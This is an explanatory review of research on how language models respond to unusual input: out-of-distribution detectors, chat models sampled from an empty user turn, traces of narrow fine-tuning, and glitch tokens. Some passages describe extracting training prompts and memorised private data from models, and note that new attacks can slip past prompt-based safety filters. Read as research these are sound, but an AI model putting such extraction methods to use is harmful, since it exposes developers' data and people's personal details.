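| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.997 |
| Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

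The classifier was best at picking out CNN/Daily Mail, but its scores for other news and for chat dialogues largely overlapped. The relative distance ranked the texts better, placing the other news collections between BBC articles and the rest.

In a second experiment, with a model that translates English into French, no score distinguished legal texts from the usual ones, and the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389. The legal texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than the held-out usual texts did, and the model translated them better. They counted as out-of-distribution only because they came from a different collection, so the low score was arguably correct.

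### Declining to answer on flagged inputs

A detector could improve the summariser by withholding its output when the input is likely to lead to a bad summary. To test this, Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN/Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues.

They measured how well each score matched the ratings by rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Perplexity had a correlation of 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues, so it predicted quality worst on the inputs where a warning mattered most. Across all four collections, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the relative distance of the summary, and 0.415 for a simple sum of the two rankings.

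When the system withheld the summaries with the worst combined scores, it removed the Reddit and chat summaries first and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN/Daily Mail summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total. The overall gain was modest, with the area under the curve of average quality against the share withheld rising from 0.458 with perplexity alone to 0.478 with the combination.

The article's distance predicted quality mainly because it reflected which collection the article came from. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.336 over all collections, but only 0.015 within the BBC articles and −0.033 within CNN/Daily Mail. It could be used to predict that chat dialogues tend to go badly, but not which CNN article would get the sentence about copyright. The summary's distance was a better predictor within CNN/Daily Mail, with a correlation of 0.177, or 0.350 when combined with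 perplexity. These figures are rough because there were only 100 ratings per collection.

### Adapting detectors from classifiers

The classifier's confidence, which the previous section compared with perplexity, is also called its maximum softmax probability. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline detector in 2016. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, f for each category, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

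p(k | x) = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The detector flags an input if the largest of these probabilities is low. One weakness is that the softmax ignores the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 8 give a top probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 2 and 0. The energy score keeps the size:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k)

It is −10.1 in the first case and −2.1 in the second, and the higher value counts as more unusual.

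Neither score needs reference data, except to choose a threshold, but both need categories. A language model's categories at each step are the tokens in its vocabulary, but a low top probability often means only that many continuations are acceptable. After "My favourite food is", no single word should have a high probability, even though the prompt is ordinary. Ren and colleagues averaged each score over the tokens of the summary. On CNN/Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.343 for softmax and 0.460 for energy, so both scores failed in the same way as perplexity.

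Distance methods adapt more easily. For a classifier, people usually fit one Gaussian per category and use the distance to the nearest one. Without categories, one Gaussian has to cover all the usual inputs, and the background has to come from elsewhere, which is why Ren and colleagues needed the web pages. The nearest-neighbour method assumes no particular shape for the distribution of hidden states. It stores the hidden states of many reference inputs and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest. With k at 1,000, it reached 0.887 on CNN/Daily Mail articles, better than the relative distance, but it did worse on the other four collections.

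A different approach measures how the network transforms an input from one layer to the next. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, call their version BLOOD. They expected training to make the transformations smooth for familiar inputs, meaning that a tiny change in one layer's hidden state causes only a small change in the next. For layer l, the score is

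φ_l(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂h_{l+1,i} / ∂h_{l,j})²

Each term measures how strongly a change in one number in the current hidden state affects one number in the next. With 1,000 numbers in each state there are a million terms, so BLOOD estimates their sum rather than computing each one. It shifts the hidden state slightly in a random direction, measures how far the next state moves along another random direction, squares the result, and averages over 50 such pairs.

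Jelenić and colleagues tested BLOOD on two text classifiers, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. It beat the other methods that need only the model, and some that also need its training data. Like perplexity, it was better at detecting shifts in background than shifts in meaning. They also found that the difference in smoothness came from training, which mostly smoothed the transformations for familiar inputs and left those for unfamiliar inputs unchanged, although on harder tasks it made those for unfamiliar inputs sharper.

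| Detector | Reference data it needs | Change for a model without categories |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None, apart from setting a threshold | Average over output tokens, or use only the tokens that name a category |
| Energy | None, apart from setting a threshold | The same |
| Mahalanobis distance | Enough usual inputs to estimate a mean and covariance | One Gaussian for all usual inputs in place of one per category |
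| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The same, plus a broad background collection | Background from general text |
| Nearest neighbours | A stored set of usual inputs | None |
| BLOOD | None, apart from setting a threshold | None in the formula, though the tests used classifiers |

### LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters

PEGASUS and RoBERTa are small models with an encoder, while chatbots are built on larger models that only predict the next token. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested the same kinds of detector on LLaMA, an early family of these larger models from Meta. They represented each text by the hidden state of its last token. For softmax and energy, they used only the first token of each category's name, such as "posi" for "positive", and renamed categories whose names began with the same token.

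The far-OOD tests compared one kind of text with very different kinds, for example short film reviews with questions and translation data. In each near-OOD test, all the texts were customer requests about the same subject, either banking or travel, and half of the request types counted as usual. For example, a request to make a transfer might be usual and a question about an account balance unusual. The table shows some of the AUROC results. The cosine detector measures the angle between a text's hidden state and those of reference texts.

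| Usual texts and model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 7B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| Film reviews, 7B fine-tuned | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Banking requests, 7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Banking requests, 65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| Banking requests, 7B fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.930 |

With either distance, all four model sizes were nearly perfect on the far-OOD tests without fine-tuning. The near-OOD tests were harder, and larger models did better on them. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the usual banking requests, the cosine detector also accepted 59% of the unusual ones when using the 7B model, but only 20% when using the 65B model.

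Liu and colleagues name cosine as the best detector, but it clearly beat Mahalanobis distance only when reference data were scarce. With plentiful data, its lead was tiny or absent. With one example per category, a fine-tuned 7B model still reached 0.905 on banking requests using cosine, while Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.5 because one example per category is too few to estimate a covariance. They attribute cosine's success to LLaMA's hidden states pointing in more varied directions than RoBERTa's, which nearly all point the same way. The average cosine similarity between two customer requests was about 0.5 in LLaMA-7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa.

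Fine-tuning the model to sort the usual texts into their categories improved the near-OOD results. It also fixed the softmax and energy detectors, which had done poorly because they depended on a category name that the model seldom produced before fine-tuning. Training LLaMA to write the category's name preserved the detectors' performance better than replacing its output layer with a classifier, which overfitted more.

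Film reviews counted as usual for the untuned LLaMA models only because the experimenters chose them as the reference texts. In another part of the study, newsgroup posts were the usual texts and the same film reviews were among the unusual ones. The distance detectors were again nearly perfect with the same frozen models. These results show that the hidden states keep different kinds of text well apart, which is useful, but they don't show that LLaMA recognises unfamiliar text.

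### Detectors in 2026

Averaging hidden states over a whole text can hide what is odd about it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, where each token's hidden state is two numbers. In usual texts, one hidden state is near (1, 1) and the other is near (−1, −1). In unusual texts, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector can't tell them apart by the distance between their averages.

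AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a vector w and gives more weight to tokens whose hidden states point in the direction of w:

z̄ = Σ aᵢ · zᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(β · w·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · w·zⱼ)

If w is (1, 1) and β is 1, the usual text's tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and their weighted average scores 1.93 along w. The unusual text's tokens get equal weights, and their average scores 0. The full method learns many such vectors, compares each weighted average with that of the whole reference collection, and adds up the squared differences. With β at 0 and as many vectors as dimensions, it reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

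On PEGASUS trained on BBC news, the new method raised the AUROC for CNN/Daily Mail articles from 0.690 with Mahalanobis distance to 0.975. With a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, the share of CNN/Daily Mail articles accepted fell from 92% to 13%. The improvement was much smaller for translation, where the average share of unusual texts accepted fell from 77% with the best earlier method to 70%. The older methods were also less stable than their first results suggested. Nearest neighbours had reached an AUROC of 0.887 on the CNN/Daily Mail articles in the earlier study but reached only 0.543 in this one, perhaps because the settings differed.

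*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a chatbot's prompts. Safety filters usually learn from examples of harmful requests, so new kinds of attack can get past them. Ganguly and colleagues instead modelled about 40,000 acceptable prompts and flagged whatever was unlike them. They converted each prompt to vectors with three text-embedding models, computed four measures of each vector's position relative to its neighbours, and modelled which combinations of the resulting 12 numbers are typical.

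The filter was very good at detecting offensive language. When set to catch 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable prompts, compared with 52% for the best rival. However, the offensive texts and the acceptable prompts came from different collections, so the filter may have partly been distinguishing online comments from instructions to an assistant.

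Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks are unusual by definition because they must depart from natural language to work. Their results only partly support this. The filter reached an AUROC of 0.97 on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but on BeaverTails, another set, its better version reached only 0.73, compared with 0.85 for a filter trained on harmful examples. A harmful request in plain English can look typical, and odd requests are often harmless. The filter also doesn't directly measure what the chatbot encodes, because it uses the embedding models' vectors rather than the chatbot's hidden states.

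Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use OOD scores for another purpose, which is to spot wrong answers. They treat each next token as a choice among categories and measure how close the last hidden state z is to the point where a different token would have won. If the leading token has weights w₁ in the output layer and a rival has w₂, the distance to the boundary between them is at least

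D = |(w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂)| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

where b₁ and b₂ are constants for the two tokens. They scale D by the size of the hidden state, average it over the most likely rivals and then over the answer, and treat a small result as a warning.

On grade-school mathematics problems, this score separated Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.696 for perplexity. On commonsense questions, the figures were 0.692 and 0.632. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. The score measures how close the model is to choosing another token, which may have little to do with how familiar the question is. For example, the model can get a long sum wrong even though a sum in ordinary notation is a familiar kind of input.

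### Whether a model's weights alone are enough

All the distance detectors need examples of usual inputs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, proposes a method that doesn't. The method makes a small change to an input, runs the network on both versions, and compares the hidden states from the middle of the network by their cosine similarity. A large drop in similarity is supposed to indicate that the model expects the input.

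The reasoning is that a network has to discard information. A network that learns to tell trucks from lizards will devote most of its internal space to differences that matter for such pictures. Other kinds of input get "pinched" into less space, so small changes to them have little effect on the hidden states. The author tried this on an image network, comparing photographs with scribbled-on copies, and reported that someone else had reproduced the method in language models.

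A reader objected that the demonstration used only four images and that the difference between the first two looked small. They also asked why a network should be equally sensitive throughout the familiar region, since its response could reasonably change quickly in some parts and slowly in others. The author replied with the account of pinching, which doesn't settle that question. Another commenter suggested training an autoencoder and measuring what it fails to reconstruct, but this requires the training data, which the proposal was meant to work without.

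BLOOD creates a more serious difficulty. Jelenić and colleagues found that networks respond less to small changes when the input is familiar, while the forum post predicts that they respond more. Both could be right about their own networks, since BLOOD measures the size of the response between neighbouring layers and the post measures a change of angle from the input to a middle layer. But someone with only the weights of a new model would not know which rule applied, and would need inputs already known to be familiar to find out.

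A more general objection is that the best possible test, a likelihood ratio, requires a description of the unusual inputs, and the model's weights do not specify which kinds of unusual input matter. *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* (2024) points out that a test against every possible alternative must fail, because some alternatives are almost identical to the usual distribution.

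Still, a model's weights do carry some information about its training data. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* sought to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers without using sample data. The study of wrong answers had a small success with language models. One of its scores requires the average hidden state over the training data, which people outside the company usually can't compute. Liu and colleagues replaced that average with the point at which the output layer scores all tokens equally, calculated from the weights alone. This gave an AUROC of 0.661 on the commonsense questions, compared with 0.628 for an average computed from similar questions. The research group EleutherAI had less success with a related idea. It added noise to a model's weights, expecting anomalous behaviour to break down faster, but found the method uncompetitive at detecting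 anomalous data.

The strong claim that weights alone reveal what a model expects is therefore doubtful. Researchers can rank inputs by how sensitive the network is to changes in them, but they need at least a few reference examples to tell which end of the ranking contains the familiar inputs.

### Why a detector does not show that the model notices

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to this whole family of methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Scores such as softmax flag an input as unusual when the model is uncertain, but a familiar input can be ambiguous. Distance scores flag an input when its hidden state is far from the rest, but the network may place a familiar input far away or an unfamiliar one close by. Li and colleagues argue that these mistakes are built into the methods, and that larger models, more data and combining the two kinds of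 score do not remove them.

Even a detector that made no mistakes would, like a probe, not show what the model does with the information. In the summariser study, the researchers, not PEGASUS, chose the reference articles, fitted the Gaussians and set the rule for withholding a summary. A simple classifier could separate PEGASUS's hidden states for CNN/Daily Mail articles from those for BBC articles almost perfectly, yet the model still wrote "All images are copyrighted".

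Input awareness would require the model to respond to the fact that the article was unusual, for instance by writing more cautiously, and PEGASUS had no training that rewarded caution. Its summary does depend on the hidden states and came out differently for the unusual article, but the same is true of any two articles, so the different summary isn't evidence of input awareness.

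## Chat models that write the user's message

The detectors in the previous section compare an input with reference texts that a researcher chose. Researchers can also find out which inputs a model gives a high probability by having it write them. A chat model can continue any text, including one that stops where a user's message would begin. The message it writes there is a sample from its predictions about users.

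### Sampling from an empty user's turn

In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this to produce training data. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only the chat-template tokens that open a user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible request followed by a token that marks the end. They then added the tokens that open the assistant's turn and let the model answer its own request.

Repeating this gave 3 million requests from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion one, without example questions or instructions about what to write. The 3 million requests took about an hour and a half on a server with four GPUs. According to labels assigned by the smaller model, more than half of the larger model's requests were for information. Creative writing came next, followed by advice, planning and mathematics. Xu and colleagues consider this mix similar to what people ask for.

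The method also works on Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. When a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) described a mathematics assistant, the model wrote mathematics questions. These models therefore have expectations about users, in the modest sense of "expectation", and those expectations depend on context.

Xu and colleagues say the method works even on models whose developers masked the user's tokens in post-training. They suggest that these models retain an "implicit memorization" of the requests, but they leave the explanation open.

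### How a model could learn this despite masking

Pre-training is the most obvious source of a chat model's ability to write user messages. The web is full of questions to forums and help desks, and the model learns to predict them because pre-training doesn't mask any text. Post-training would then only have to link the chat template's opening tokens to this kind of text.

Some of the later training may also be unmasked. Developers increasingly mix post-training data into earlier stages, which normally have no mask. Others leave out the mask by mistake. In an online discussion of this mistake, one researcher described a customer-service model that made a sexual comment during a demonstration to a potential customer. Its developer eventually worked out that a user had once written the comment to the model. In another anecdote from the discussion, an interpretability tool indicated that a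 model had oddly strong expectations about how the human would behave before the human had said anything, which led the researcher to discover that someone had trained the model without a mask. This anecdote is weak evidence because it doesn't specify the tool or the model. Sampling some user turns would also have revealed the missing mask.

An assistant's reply can also contain the user's words, for example when it begins by restating the question. Those words are part of the assistant's turn, so they count towards the error. However, a model can learn to copy a passage in its context without learning to write a new one.

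There is also a mathematical possibility. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, consider one training step on an answer A to a question Q. If θ stands for the model's parameters before the step, θ′ for those after it and η for the step size, then approximately

log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η · ∇log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇log P(Q; θ)

The first gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more probable, and the second is the direction that makes the question more probable. If the two are similar enough for their dot product to be positive, training on the answer also raises the probability of the question. This might happen when the question and answer use the same specialised vocabulary, for example. The researchers present this explanation as speculation.

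Masked training can strongly affect how a model writes the user's turn. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had models answer a question and then write the user's next turn. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples from longer conversations, with the user's tokens masked. On two benchmarks, the share of its user turns that reacted to the answer it had just given rose from 1–2% to 46–48%. The training also reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 63% to 40%.

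### Comparing the samples with known training data

Meta has not released Llama's post-training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether the user requests Llama writes are copied from it. Barbero and colleagues instead used OLMo 2 13B, whose developers published everything, including 939,000 examples from its main post-training stage. They prompted the model with the opening tokens of the chat template, sampled a million texts, and looked for the closest training example to each.

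Their measure of similarity relies on an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector of length 1. The score is the dot product of two such vectors, and they counted 0.95 or more as a match. For comparison, they also used a string measure based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

The usual threshold here is 0.9. The two measures can disagree considerably. For example, OLMo generated a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training data contain the same question with different wrong options, and the pair had an embedding score of 0.986 but a string score of only 0.699. Hardly any samples matched by the string measure. Barbero and colleagues report match rates as distributions rather than a single percentage, but estimate that string matching misses at least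 nine in ten matches.

The template moves the output towards the post-training data. The average score of the closest match was 0.892 for 1,000 samples that began with the template and 0.857 for 1,000 that began with only a start-of-text token. Even with the template, the average score is too low to count as a match.

Two features of the comparison make it hard to tell how much the model memorised. The researchers embedded each question together with its answer, so part of the similarity comes from assistant text that the model was trained to produce. The training data also contain many variants of the same exercises, so a new exercise from the same source might score as highly as a memorised one. In one sample, Emily was 54 inches tall and grew more than her brother, while in the matching training example she was 55 inches tall and had a sister. Whether or not the model memorised particular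 exercises, it has learned what this kind of training prompt looks like.

### Prompts that reinforcement learning never trained on

The result for Open-Reasoner-Zero is more surprising. Its developers trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The problems are only inputs, so their tokens do not appear in the training objective.

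Barbero and colleagues gave this model the standard introduction to a problem but left out the problem. In 100,000 samples, the model consistently wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions were word-for-word copies of training problems, including one on finding the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2)/(2 + 3z). The model also assigned many training problems a higher probability after reinforcement learning than before, with some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

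They don't know what caused this. The base model may have seen some of these problems in pre-training, and reinforcement learning could then have made them easier to retrieve. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) found such an effect in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. After reinforcement learning on unrelated facts, they could extract 37.0% of memorised personal details word for word from DeepSeek-V3.1, up from 15.5%. One could test this explanation for Open-Reasoner-Zero by checking whether similar problems left out of its training became equally more probable.

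*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning give increasingly similar answers when repeatedly asked a problem used in that training, while their answers to new problems remain varied. But a well-practised method of solving a problem would have this effect even if nothing in the model registered that the problem was familiar.

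### How far the predictions are from real users

Real people write differently from the prompts in training sets. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how well models predict what real people write. They also trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's turns instead of the assistant's. They started with the base version of Llama 3 8B and trained it on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT from a collection called WildChat. The model also received a short summary of what the user wanted.

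The researchers then tested the models on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. Without the summary, the perplexity of the users' messages was 90.0 for the base model, 40.3 for Llama's chat version and 14.9 for UserLM-8b. With the summary, the figures were 40.9, 36.3 and 7.4. The chat version predicted real users' messages somewhat better than the base model, but far worse than UserLM-8b, which was trained on such messages.

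They also compared how the models behaved when playing the user. The table gives percentages, except for the row on ending conversations, which uses the F1 score (100 is perfect).

| Measure | Llama 3 8B chat | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 81.3 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the summary | 24.0 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 3.5 | 1.4 | 63.5 | |
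| Rated human-written by an AI-text detector | 0.2 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 63.3 | 38.9 | 94.0 | |
| Keeping to the original request | 78.1 | 71.0 | 94.7 | |

To test whether a model stayed in the user's role, the researchers had it ask a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o usually tried to supply it. The choice of simulated user also affects how well an assistant scores. In simulated conversations about mathematics and programming, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

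The method may explain part of this gap. The chat models had instructions to play a user, whereas the Magpie method gives no instructions and has the model generate text from the start of the user's turn. A model might play a user badly and still predict a user's message fairly well. OpenAI controls GPT-4o's chat template, so outsiders can't test it with the Magpie method.

Newer models imitate users better but are still easy to tell from real people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real users in WildChat. A model described each user's behavior, and the descriptions were grouped into 500 clusters. The paper then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 means identical) to compare how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster. For coding conversations, the divergence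 from real users was 0.246 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.248 for GPT-5.4 and 0.349 for UserLM-8b, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users. For writing, UserLM-8b was the closest at 0.411, although its training data overlapped with the test data. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated users 91% to 99.6% of the time. On coding tasks, Gemini's simulated users greeted and thanked the assistant too much and were seldom as terse or commanding as real users.

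Models are especially poor at writing the user's second message. When Shekkizhar and colleagues always chose the most probable next token, Qwen3.5 models repeated the original request in 78.5% of cases, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models repeated the assistant's answer in 70%. Random sampling sometimes helped. For Qwen3.5-27B on school mathematics, it raised the share of genuine follow-ups from 0% to 22%.

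### Which users a chat model predicts

The evidence suggests that a chat model's predictions of user messages are closer to its training prompts than to what real users write. The template moved OLMo's output towards its post-training data, and Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced whole training problems. When Barbero and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct an empty user turn, it once began with "Okay, so I need to figure out" and worked through a nested square root. Reasoning models begin answers this way, but few users would begin a conversation like that. If much of the post-training data consisted of single exchanges, as Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest, that could also explain why models repeat the request.

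This conclusion is indirect, because most of the models compared with real users have private training prompts. The two distributions can also overlap, since developers may use logged conversations for post-training. It is also unclear whether post-training makes a model better or worse at imitating real users. Llama's chat version predicted real users' messages better than its base version did, but this may be partly because it was familiar with the conversation format. Naous and colleagues obtained better user models when they started from the base version. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3.5-4B behaved more like real users than the chat version did.

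As a result, a chatbot might predict a carefully worded exam question with five options very well and a real user's "no, shorter" poorly, although messages like the second are much more common in real conversations.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on a single subject can leave a bias that is present before the model has any relevant input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after such fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's hidden state in the middle layer from the other's and averaged the differences:

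δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

They then found the tokens this average most resembled, and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary", and the steered model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking.

An AI agent that received these results and could send each model five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Removing the direction of δ from the hidden states made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, but it made two of the three tested models better at predicting ordinary text. The bias therefore affected the output, and the researchers regard it as a form of overfitting.

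The trace looks like a strong expectation about the subject of the text that comes next. It appears even on unrelated web pages, so it is not a response to a mismatch between the page and the training data. It also seems specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, and mixing in as much general text as fine-tuning text was enough to make the agent fail.

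### Why sampling does not show that a model notices odd messages

Sampling user messages from a chat model can't test its reaction to an odd message, because each token is sampled from the model's own probabilities and the result is rarely unusual by its predictions. When a real message arrives, those predictions don't directly affect the reply. A model could predict users perfectly without ever comparing their messages with its predictions.

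A message can also be rare among the samples without having a low probability compared with other messages. The message of 1,700 apples is more probable than many individual requests, but like 100 heads in a row from the biased coin, it would almost never turn up in a sample.

A better test presents something odd and checks whether the model reacts. Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off at least the last quarter of the assistant's answer, then had the model write the user's next turn. On school mathematics, the share of user turns that reacted to the answer rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for gpt-oss-120b. One such turn was "Complete your answer." Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0%. The first two models evidently used the answer's incompleteness, at least when predicting what a user would say. But they may have learned this response specifically for unfinished answers, and the experiment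 did not test whether they would react to an unusual message from the user.

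## What changes inside a model given untrained tokens, typos and hard questions

When testing how a model reacts to unusual input, it helps to use input that is certainly unlike its training data. Most models have some tokens in their vocabulary that almost never appeared in training, and these can be used for such tests. Typos also work for a small model whose training text contained none.

### Tokens that training almost never used

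Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across such tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were sorting the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into clusters of related words, using the vector that represents each token at the model's input. When they looked for the token nearest the center of each cluster, they kept getting the same odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

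ChatGPT could not repeat these strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it wrote "182". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions sometimes gave an unrelated word, sometimes replied "I can't hear you", and once answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." People now call these strings glitch tokens.

Untrained tokens arise because developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token. A string that is common in this sample gets its own token, even if the model's training text hardly contains it. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp*, readers traced several of these tokens to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards,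 one number per comment. One member, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times (Willison, 2023, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*). The usernames were frequent enough to become tokens, but before training the models, OpenAI probably filtered out comments that contained only a number.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found support for this explanation by comparing models. They tested about a thousand suspicious tokens in each and confirmed 49 severely under-trained ones in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, had 200. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary came from its own training data, had only 10. In most models, such tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

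### How the weights reveal them

Land and Bartolo found likely untrained tokens without running the models. In most models, a token's input vector changes during training only when the token appears in the text, apart from weight decay, a common rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. An unused token's vector therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value, so an unusually short vector suggests that the token is untrained.

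The unembedding also has a vector for each token, and training adjusts all of these at every step, because raising the probability of the right token means lowering the others. Tokens that are never the right answer all move in the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of n tokens that they knew to be unused, such as placeholders, and measured how far the vector v of any other token pointed away from this average:

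u = (1/n) · Σ vᵢ

distance = 1 − (v · u) / (‖v‖ · ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means the token looks unused. On OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, both measures closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. Land and Bartolo then tested behaviour with prompts that would make a model repeat any normal token. In OLMo, 191 tokens never reached an output probability of 1%, and 175 of them were among the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious from the weights.

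A model's weights alone can reveal which single tokens it has not seen, but not whether a message made of ordinary tokens is strange. Closeness to the average of all input vectors, the sign that led to the original discovery of glitch tokens, is also less reliable than it seemed. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, found that glitch tokens lay unusually close to this average in GPT-J but unusually far from it in GPT2-xl.

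### Whether models notice glitch tokens

A glitch token differs from a string that is merely new. GPT-J, shown three examples of copying, repeated only 17 of 85 glitch tokens, but it repeated all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. The nonsense strings were presumably new to the model too, but they consisted of tokens it had learned to copy.

Because training pushes the output probability of unused tokens towards zero, a glitch token has a very high surprisal almost wherever it appears. It also disturbs the model's internal activity. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 to repeat each token in its vocabulary and recorded its internal activity. The tokens it failed to repeat differed from the others in their attention patterns and in the activity of the step that updates each token's vector. These differences were largest in the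 upper layers, from the nineteenth on. A classifier trained on such recordings from five models identified glitch tokens with an average F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers defined glitch tokens by the model's failure to repeat them, so the classifier may partly detect the coming mistake instead of the token's unfamiliarity.

A model that replies "I can't hear you" to an untrained token may have registered a gap in the question without registering an unfamiliar token. One reader of the original post asked ChatGPT what "龍喚士" was, and it replied that the question didn't contain enough information. When the reader asked it to repeat the question, it wrote "What is?", so its first reply suited a question with a missing word.

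In other cases the model gave no sign of a problem. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-3 model that was asked about the game studio Nitrome in a question where a missing space produced the token " TheNitrome". The model wrote about curry dishes, but answered correctly when the space was restored. GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced a glitch token with a wrong string and then could not tell the token and the string apart. These models' hidden states contained an anomaly that affected their answers and that an outsider could detect, but the models could not report it reliably.

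### Detection and repair in 2026

Newer detectors look for glitch tokens by their effect on the model's predictions. For example, GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). This fits the earlier finding that a surprising token made Llama's next prediction less certain.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tasks on 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens. The paper also cites user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

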